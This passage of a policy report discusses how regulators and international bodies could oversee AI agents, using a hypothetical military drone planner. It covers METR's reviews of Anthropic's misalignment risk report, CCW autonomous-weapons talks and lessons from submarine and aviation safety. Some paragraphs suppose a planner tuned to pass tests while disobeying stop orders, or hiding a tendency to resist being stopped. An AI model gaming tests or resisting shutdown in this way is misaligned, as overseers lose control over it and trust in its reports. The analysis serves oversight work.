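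The other problem is independence. The government that can hold back a model is also a large customer, and in June it was in court with Anthropic over the terms on which it could use Claude. Even if officials kept the two disputes separate, nobody outside the government could confirm it.

Just Security makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that the review should be mandatory because a voluntary one can't bind a developer who refuses. One statute could address both complaints by requiring the review and published criteria, and by letting developers appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

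### Singapore and Australia: guidance without an inspector

Singapore has tried a gentler approach. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks in advance and limit what each agent can reach
- make named people accountable, with approval points for important actions
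- build technical controls, test them and monitor the agent in use
- give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

This is sensible advice on filling in a responsibility matrix, and a small company could follow it without waiting for a law. But the framework creates no new penalty for ignoring the advice and does not provide for inspections. Mohanty recommends a middle course in which AI developers and major deployers make voluntary commitments that an independent party verifies and certifies.

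*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, deals with agents that interact with other organisations' agents. It sorts multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share.

| Level of shared governance | Example with the drone planner | Who can fix a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation governs every agent | Eight copies belonging to one army | The army |
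| Several organisations agree on rules | An ally's planner shares the airspace | The allies together |
| Nobody governs the whole | The planner exchanges data with unknown commercial agents | Partly the army, partly whoever runs the shared infrastructure |

The army's stop function works fully only in the top row. If the planners of two allied armies keep reacting to each other's movements, each planner may be behaving exactly as its owner specified, and neither army can correct the other's planner. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and describe the gaps that no existing party can close, but make no policy recommendations.

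Their analysis also sets aside cases in which the people in charge break the agreed rules. Those are the cases for which a regulator is most necessary. If the ally had promised to give way and then quietly changed its settings, an agreement between the armies would help only if somebody could inspect both planners. (Between states, that somebody would probably have to come from an international body.)

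### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, has shown how much an outside reviewer can check without a regulator's powers. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked that argument for METR in October.

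The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and ran no tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

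They couldn't establish that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. This is a serious limit, since the reassurance depended on model weaknesses that may disappear with each new model.

METR had access to much more internal data for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The November assessment was better informed than the October review, which was based on one document, but readers could no longer see the whole review and had to trust METR about much of the evidence.

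METR also used this wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A regulator in that position could have required Anthropic to address this concern before going further.

Anthropic's chief executive has compared outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR, one such evaluator, has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges seems right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's power, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but undervalues what METR can do without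 that power. METR's October review corrected the impression that the public report gave of Anthropic's monitoring, which no government inspector had done.

### Can a regulator check what it understands less well?

Developers will nearly always know more about their models than regulators do, and they can pay experts more. A regulator that tried to repeat a developer's whole analysis would probably do it late and badly. But if it leaves the work to the developer, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, it loses its independence.

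A regulator can put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy a system. It then has to judge their evidence, which is easier than producing it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that developers' work on the most advanced AI can be subject to limits that outsiders can verify and audit.

Testing with new scenarios works well for the planner's stop function. Suppose the contractor has tuned the planner to pass all of the agency's test scenarios, but it still disobeys 1 stop order in 10 in new scenarios. A regulator that writes 30 new scenarios, each with one stop order, has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). To write them, its inspectors need to know what a real mission looks like, but not how the model works.

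Checking only a sample of old test records can miss a decisive error. If the agency's testers marked one failure as a success, an inspector who reads 50 of the 299 records at random has only a 17 per cent chance of finding it, and that one failure should have disqualified the bid. Reading all 299 at five minutes each would take about 25 hours, which is little time to spend checking a system that flies over people's houses.

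Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains the limits of demanding evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to do well on the benchmark. An inspector with a stopwatch can check that the planner stops within five seconds, but METR's experience suggests that even experts with good access would struggle to check that it has no hidden tendency to resist being stopped.

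The regulator's ignorance is therefore less of a problem for the first claim than the objection implies, and for the second, the developer is ignorant too. If nobody can produce adequate evidence, a regulator with legal power can refuse permission or restrict the planner to missions where resistance would do little harm. The regulator would still need a few specialists who could tell a weak safety argument from a strong one, but for most of the planner's control duties, it should first hire statisticians and people who have flown drone missions.

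## What international bodies can take on

A national regulator can stop its own army from using its planner, but it has no power over a planner that the army across the river may be using. Controlling both requires an agreement between states, and an international body could help with five tasks.

| Task | Example with the drone planner | Who does it for military AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set norms | Agree that every planner needs a working stop function | A group of government experts in Geneva, but only for lethal autonomous weapons |
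| Share incident reports | Tell other armies about an update that loosened "near the crossing" | No international body |
| Build confidence between rivals | Warn the other bank that a drone has stopped responding | No standing body, though states discuss their practices at summits |
| Verify compliance | Check that the other army's planner stops when ordered | No international body |
| Judge breaches | Decide whether a state owes compensation for a strike | International courts, if the states involved accept their jurisdiction |

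For civil agents, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a database of AI incidents. The database draws on press reports, so it is unlikely to include a fault in classified military software.

### How the Geneva conference stopped short of a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, is the main forum for norms on autonomous weapons. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

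On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the CCW's expert group agreed on a set of "elements" that a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons could contain. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered them a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiations, and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to start them. A Japanese news report on the final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compares the outcome with what states had proposed.

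| | Seven states' proposal | US proposal | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | A new binding protocol | A non-binding document | An instrument whose legal force is still open |
| Deadline | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | First version by the end of 2029 | Report to the 2028 annual meeting |
| Meeting days | 25 in 2027 | 10 a year | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The expert group will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

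*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text read "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing humanitarian law applies in full, that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

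The United States agrees that autonomy can protect civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It also argues that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes, and can follow it at once without waiting for ratification.

Austria replied that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The seven states added that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements, since another round of discussion would only repeat the last one.

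The American point about revision is a good one for technical detail, such as which kinds of jamming a test should include. It is weaker for basic duties, because an army will need to be able to stop its planner whatever model is inside it. Civil aviation provides for both by putting its principles in a treaty and its technical standards in annexes, which a council can amend without a new treaty.

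The harder problem for a binding treaty is who would join. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty without these countries would leave out several of the armies most likely to use such weapons. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has had the same problem. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbours have left.

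Supporters of a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that a majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, can trigger a negotiating conference under Article 8. Jurist reports that the coalition counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, though some of them might hesitate to sign a request for a conference. A few states could probably still block the text, because Article 8 has states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as" the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

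The CCW is also a small operation, able to draft norms but not to inspect anybody's drones. One year's expert meetings, ten days in all, will cost an estimated $348,700, and the conference gave the support staff one extra full-time post. The parties' shortened 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### What the text would ask of states

The agreed elements cover a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without a human operator's intervention. The unarmed river-crossing planner is outside this definition. If the army linked the planner to artillery and an officer approved each strike, it would probably still be outside, because the officer's approval would be a human intervention.

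The boundary is unclear, though. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but now they only have to operate together. If the sensors and programs in a network that feed a weapon change from hour to hour, nobody may be able to list the parts in advance. Read literally, the definition could even cover a component that is merely capable of contributing to a strike.

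The group's chair was more precise about who chooses the target, according to a United Nations transcript from 4 September. A system meets the definition if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the software chooses among them, but not if the planners pick a particular formation themselves. Just Security's swarm, sent against one tank formation, would start outside the definition but would seem to fall within it mid-flight if the tanks scattered and the swarm began searching for any tanks.

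The version the experts finally agreed on dropped several control duties and was less demanding than the group's *Rolling text* (2025) and a draft from July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the July draft's requirement of predictability and reliability. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia led the removal of this requirement and others in the last 15 hours of the talks. That report relies on anonymous sources, but Austria also complained at a September meeting that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute, and France listed further gaps there.

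| Control duty | Earlier drafts | Agreed elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | Use the weapon under a responsible chain of command | Kept |
| Mission limits | Limit targets, duration, area and scale | Kept |
| Stopping | Be able to deactivate the weapon in time | Kept, where feasible |
| Reliability | Make targeting adequately predictable and reliable | Removed |
| Human review | Have a person assess what the law requires | Requirement to review targets removed, according to Yu |
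| Changes during a mission | No significant change by the software without a person | Missing, according to France |
| Updates | Review changes that significantly affect targeting | Missing, according to France |
| Accountability | Responsibility can't pass to machines, and states must investigate incidents | First part kept, practical details unsettled |

The gap on updates is the one that would have mattered in the farmhouse accident. It may still close, because the United States also wants more work on when to review a modified system. The missing reliability requirement will probably be harder to restore. Without it, a state could keep a proper chain of command over a weapon whose behavior nobody in the chain can predict.

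Even the full 2025 draft put nearly all its duties on "States". It required them to ensure that people can understand the controls, operators are trained and incidents are investigated, but it didn't specify whether the developer, the procurement agency or the commander should do the work. This is reasonable for a treaty, since countries organise their armies differently, but each state would still have to fill in its own responsibility matrix.

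The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it doubts that software could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would exclude a bus that carried troops in the morning, which may be full of civilians by the afternoon. The second rule would be fairly easy to write into a procurement specification, since it amounts to a list of permitted target types.

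### Voluntary declarations

States have also made promises outside the CCW. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) the same year. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported its terms in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

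| Document | Who signed | Who should do what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; armed forces test systems, train staff and can switch systems off |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | States draw up national frameworks |
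| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Humans stay responsible and accountable for use and effects |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | States keep clear chains of command, test systems and share information on oversight |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Signatories support outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents |

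The Political Declaration divides duties most usefully, because it distinguishes senior officials from the staff who use a system. But it has no body to check whether either group carries out its duties. The Paris Call has developers among its signatories, so it could in principle cover the AI firm in the farmhouse case, and its shared alerts come closest to international incident reporting. However, it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. The fall from about 60 signatures in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña suggests that a voluntary text doesn't necessarily gain support as it becomes more specific.

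### A state answers for its planner whatever the contract says

International law already settles when a state is responsible for an act, which the declarations leave vague. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility, and international courts treat many of them as customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act if international law attributes the act to it and the act breaches one of its international obligations.

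The conduct of armed forces is usually simple to attribute to a state. They are organs of the state, so what they do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A private company's conduct also counts as the state's when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

| Event | Is it the state's conduct? |
| --- | --- |
| The army uses the planner to direct fire at a truck | Yes |
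| A contractor's staff fly the drones on the army's orders | Yes |
| The contractor's staff attack something on their own initiative | Only if the state controlled that operation or had legally given them public powers |
| The AI firm releases a careless update to all its customers | Not usually, but the army's use of the updated model is |

A contract can't change these answers. Even if the contractor has promised to cover all damage, the other country can still claim from the state, and the ministry can then recover its money from the contractor.

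A state is responsible only if the conduct attributed to it also broke a rule, and many rules of war require care rather than a particular result. An attacker, for example, must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If the army retested the planner after every update and a very rare failure still sent a shell into a truck, the state may not have broken that rule. If the army skipped the retest, the state would find it much harder to argue that it took every feasible precaution. The records of who carried out each control duty could therefore decide an international case as well as a domestic one.

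Getting a judgment from an international court is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and a government may not want to show its logs. Iran sued the United States in that court after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The court therefore never ruled on whether the crew had been careful enough or the ship's combat system adequate.

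### Counting plutonium and auditing governments

Two international agencies show what stronger supervision could look like. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise civil aviation.

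| | IAEA | ICAO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it inspects | Nuclear material and sites | A government's laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations |
| Main methods | Measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Documents, interviews and visits |
| After a bad result | Its board can report the state to the UN Security Council | It publishes the result, and other states can restrict the country's airlines |
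| Main military gap | Nuclear-armed states' weapons programmes | Military aircraft |

The IAEA can do much of its work by accounting:

expected stock = opening stock + material received − material sent out

If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received none and sent out 20, it should have 80 left. If inspectors find only 72, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes a first bomb would need. But inspectors can check only if the state lets them in. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

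The same accounting doesn't work for software. An army that copies its planner 800 times still has the original, so nothing is missing. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and compare it with the version on a drone, but the army could install a different version after they left. Suppose 20 of an army's 400 drones carry a forbidden version. Inspectors who check 8 drones at random have about a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, but almost no chance if the army has a few hours' warning and can reinstall the approved version.

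The forbidden version may also look much like the permitted one. The same planner could watch a crossing or choose targets for artillery, depending on a few settings and a radio link. A thorough inspection would also reveal weaknesses to a rival, such as which kind of jamming defeats the stop function. States guard this information. Before joining the consensus in September, Turkey stated for the record that the report did not require anyone to share source code or training data, as the United Nations transcript shows.

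An audit like ICAO's avoids some of these problems because it covers the institutions around the software. Auditors could ask whether a state has an acceptance test, testers independent of the supplier, a rule about retesting updates, and enough lawyers to review new weapons. This wouldn't prove that any particular planner stops when ordered, but a convincing testing organisation takes years to build and is hard to fake, while an army can swap software in an hour.

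The main obstacle to international audits of military AI is that an army loses nothing by refusing one. By contrast, a country that fails an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) may lose its airlines' access to profitable destinations. Allies could create a similar incentive by allowing an AI planner into shared airspace only if its owner had passed an audit. That would be a sensible place to start, although it would give adversaries no reason to accept audits.

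### Should rivals exchange control scores?

Sahoo's framework includes a common control score for states, the Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures of control. If both armies at the river reported their scores, each might worry less that the other's drones would do something their commander hadn't ordered.

The scores would first have to be comparable. The same partly obeyed correction can score 0.40 or 0.67 depending on the target, so two armies with identical planners and identical problems could send each other quite different scores. They could fix this by agreeing on the targets.

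Ensuring honest reports is harder. Suppose that half of all armies control their planners well and report a score above 0.8. If every other army also reports a score above 0.8, the chance that an army with such a score has good control is still 50 per cent. If checks stopped four in five of the badly controlled armies from lying, the chance would rise to about 83 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.6). The exchange is therefore informative only with verification, which software makes very difficult.

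Live scores would also be dangerous to share, because a rival could spoof a sensor, watch the score fall and learn which tricks work. Old test scores would be safer to share, but they wouldn't show how the planner was behaving now.

It would be more useful for rivals to exchange methods. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence. India wanted a forum for comparing practices. An army could describe how it tests whether its AI planner obeys orders to stop, without revealing which tests the planner failed.

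They could also agree on what to do when control fails. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, with regular meetings but no inspections of each other's vessels. The armies at the river could agree on a message that means "we no longer control this drone", sent with its last known position. To discourage armies from using the message to disown deliberate attacks, the agreement could let the other side shoot down any drone named in a message and keep the state that sent the drone responsible for whatever it hit.

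## How submarines, military aircraft and airliners divided the same duties

No international body inspects drone planners, so national institutions must do most of the work of controlling them. Armed forces and aviation regulators have spent decades dividing similar duties for other dangerous machines, often changing the division after a fatal accident.

| System | Who built it | Who bought it | Who ran it | Who checked it |
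| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US military equipment under MIL-STD-882E | A contractor | A programme manager | A military unit | Senior officials, with the users' agreement for higher risks |
| US Navy submarines | Private and naval shipyards | Navy programme managers | The fleet | A technical authority and a separate safety office |
| RAF Nimrod | Firms that became part of BAE Systems | The Ministry of Defence | The RAF | BAE Systems and a ministry project team, with QinetiQ as adviser |
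| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Airlines | Airlines | The Federal Aviation Administration, partly through Boeing's own staff |

### A higher risk needs a more senior signature

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is its standard method for finding hazards in equipment, reducing them and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. The department issued a minor change in September 2023, and a working group later found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega's conference briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). A full successor, MIL-STD-882F, was to follow only if the group recommended one. None seems to have appeared, since an Air Force supplement of May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites revision E.

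Suppose the hazard is that a drone flown by the planner falls on an occupied house. The assessors first rate the hazard's severity, from Catastrophic down to Negligible. Any hazard that could cause a death is Catastrophic, including this one, even if most such crashes would only break roof tiles. They then rate its probability and use a table to find the risk level for that severity and probability. The Pentagon's purchasing rules specified who could accept each level. The probabilities below are invented, but the rest follows from the standard and those rules.

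| Design | Probability across the fleet | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner may fly anywhere | Occasional (will occur several times) | High | The armed service's top acquisition official |
| Flight software blocks routes over houses | Remote (unlikely, but reasonable to expect) | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| The drones also carry parachutes | Improbable (unlikely but possible) | Medium | The programme manager |

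The official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and again if experience later shows the risk is higher than the official thought. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users at the same level as the official must also agree. This makes sense because a captain would find it hard to refuse a general.

The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is to remove the hazard, followed by changing the design, adding safety features, adding warnings and, last, using procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill. An army that only told the officer on watch to keep the drones away from houses would be using the weakest remedy.

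The method is vulnerable to optimistic ratings because the programme manager and the contractor do much of the assessment, and both want the project to go ahead. If they rate the falling drone Improbable instead of Remote, the programme manager can accept the risk without asking a superior or the users. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, by the same arithmetic as the stop test, so the rating will depend heavily on judgment.

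The standard says that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data, so assessors also consider how much control the software has. The highest category of control is for software that controls dangerous hardware when nobody can intervene safely, which would fit the copies of the planner on drones that have lost radio contact. If a failure of such software could kill someone, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

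A contractor can do this for the flight software but not for a closed commercial model. Even with full access to the model, reading its code would reveal little, because its behaviour comes mostly from its trained weights. If the programme can't complete the analysis for software this critical, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk. Most planners built on closed models would probably go to that official for a decision. That seems right, because a poorly understood model warrants more senior attention. Britain's JSP 936 is more lenient about untested controls.

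### SUBSAFE: three offices that can each stop a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. According to the Navy's best reconstruction, given to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

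The Navy had been warned during Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, when inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. About 14 per cent were substandard, which suggests around 420 bad joints on the whole submarine. But the inspectors were allowed to test only as many as they could without delaying the ship.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if water comes in. The programme now divides this work among three offices.

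| Office | What it decides | Equivalent for the drone planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme management | Cost and schedule, within the technical rules | When the army gets a new version |
| Technical authority | The technical standards and any exceptions to them | What counts as stopping, and how many failures are acceptable |
| Safety and quality assurance | Whether the work and the records meet the standards | Whether the 299 stop trials took place as recorded |

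A programme manager can't relax a standard to meet a deadline, because only the technical authority can approve an exception. Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager shows the evidence to a certifying official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can halt the process until its concern is resolved.

The evidence consists of signed records of inspections, tests and repairs, which Sullivan calls the basis of certification. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later repairs a critical part has to sign for the repair too. The same rule would suit the planner well. A contractor who lost the logs of the planner's stop test would have to run the test again, even if the contractor claimed that the planner had passed.

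### What the loss record can show

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and it has never lost a submarine with that certification.

This is impressive, but the comparison with 1915 exaggerates the improvement because losses were already becoming rarer.

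| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1915 to 1944 | 13 | One every 2.3 years |
| 1945 to April 1963 | 3, including Thresher | One every 6 years |
| After Thresher, to 2003 | 1, not certified | One in 40 years |

Only one of the three losses between 1945 and 1963 was clearly the kind of accident SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. USS Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fires, and USS Stickleback sank in 1958 after a collision. If relevant losses had continued at the rate of one in 18 years without SUBSAFE, the Navy should have expected about two in the next 40 years, with about a one in nine chance of none (e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11). The period before SUBSAFE was also bound to end with a loss, because a loss led the Navy to create the programme. The fleet's size and the design of its submarines also changed.

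The loss record is even weaker evidence for dividing the work among three offices, because the Navy didn't make the safety office independent until September 1985, when SUBSAFE was already 22 years old. The office's audits and a separate senior review then found that people had become complacent and were beginning to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. These findings are better evidence for independent checking than the loss record is, since the auditors found the decline before any certified submarine had been lost.

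The three offices are independent of each other but belong to the same Navy command. They can protect a submarine from a rushed programme manager, but would be a weaker check on the command's own leaders. The planner would still need an outside regulator to check those leaders.

### The Nimrod: three signatures and very little reading

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling.

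The danger had been there for years, and the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for work that should have found it. New rules in 2002 required each type of military aircraft to have a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it is safe enough for its intended use. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official review of the accident. The summary of his findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

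| Organisation | Its task | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems | Find and assess the hazards | Left 40 per cent of them open and 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the impression that the work was complete |
| Ministry project team | Manage the work and judge the remaining risks | Put a relatively junior person in charge, failed to read the reports carefully and rated the fatal hazard "tolerable" |
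| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | Signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |

Each organisation could treat the others as a safeguard. BAE Systems had a customer and an adviser who were supposed to catch its mistakes. The project team had an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser, and QinetiQ could assume that the project team knew its own aircraft. Most people involved also thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. This is worse than the slacking in Cymek's experiments on pairs of inspectors, where the second inspector at least looked at the images.

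The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have caught the errors. But none of those at its home base had any part in the safety case and few knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several mistakes that they could probably have corrected in minutes:

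- The safety case relied on equipment to detect and put out a fire in the compartment where this one started, but the compartment had no such equipment.
- It assumed that crews used the hot pipe only to start the engines, when they routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the aircraft on operations were having about one leak a fortnight.

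A safety case for the planner could go wrong in the same way, for example by describing radio contact as continuous when every officer on watch knows it drops behind the hill.

### Named people who must stop the flying

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement welcoming its response (Haddon-Cave 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within defence, and made individual officers responsible for the risk to life from each aircraft type.

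These officers are called duty holders. Each service chief is a duty holder by virtue of the post and appoints others by name at two lower levels, subject to the regulator's approval. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, duty holders are personally and legally accountable for keeping the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't show that it is, they should stop routine flying. They answer to the defence secretary through a separate chain, and their ordinary commanders may not direct or influence their safety decisions.

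The rules also deal with pressure to save money. Haddon-Cave blamed part of the Nimrod failure on years of cuts and reorganisation, including a target of reducing costs by 20 per cent. Now, if the ministry overrules a duty holder's objection in the annual budget round, a named senior official must take responsibility for that decision, and the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk.

Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each aircraft's safety case. The current rules instead make a duty holder with experience of flying operations the owner, which is probably better, because a regulator that owned the safety case would be checking its own work.

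The most useful idea for AI agents is the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the duty holder accepts the risk. For the planner, the envelope could specify one model version, up to eight drones, no weapons, and jamming no stronger than in the tests. A commander with an urgent need may go outside the envelope but then takes over the risk from the duty holder. The commander must be ready to justify the decision, and the exception should normally last no more than 72 hours. If the drones flew into heavy jamming and one hit a house, investigators would know whether to question the duty holder who set the limit or the commander who exceeded it.

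Duty holders are responsible for air safety, but not for the risk from hostile action. They would therefore be responsible if a drone fell on a farmhouse, but probably not if it reported a civilian truck as a target. An army would need a second named owner for mistakes in identifying targets.

Naming owners didn't by itself produce good safety cases. The regulator's audits later found that people still didn't understand well how to develop and use them, and that too many were just collections of documents with no argument connecting them. The rules also make the programme's senior owner responsible for the safety case while the aircraft is in development, until it passes to the duty holder.

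### The 737 MAX: when the manufacturer's staff do the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers didn't know about the change.

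The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames engineers' faulty assumptions, Boeing management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Good Morning America reported that the committee's chairman called the aircraft "compliant and not safe".

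An expert panel that reviewed the process for the transport secretary defended delegation (Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020). It wanted some changes but opposed dismantling the system. According to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, the panel considered the process effective and a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system. This is a fair point, since an airliner needs a vast number of routine checks and the FAA would struggle to do them all itself.

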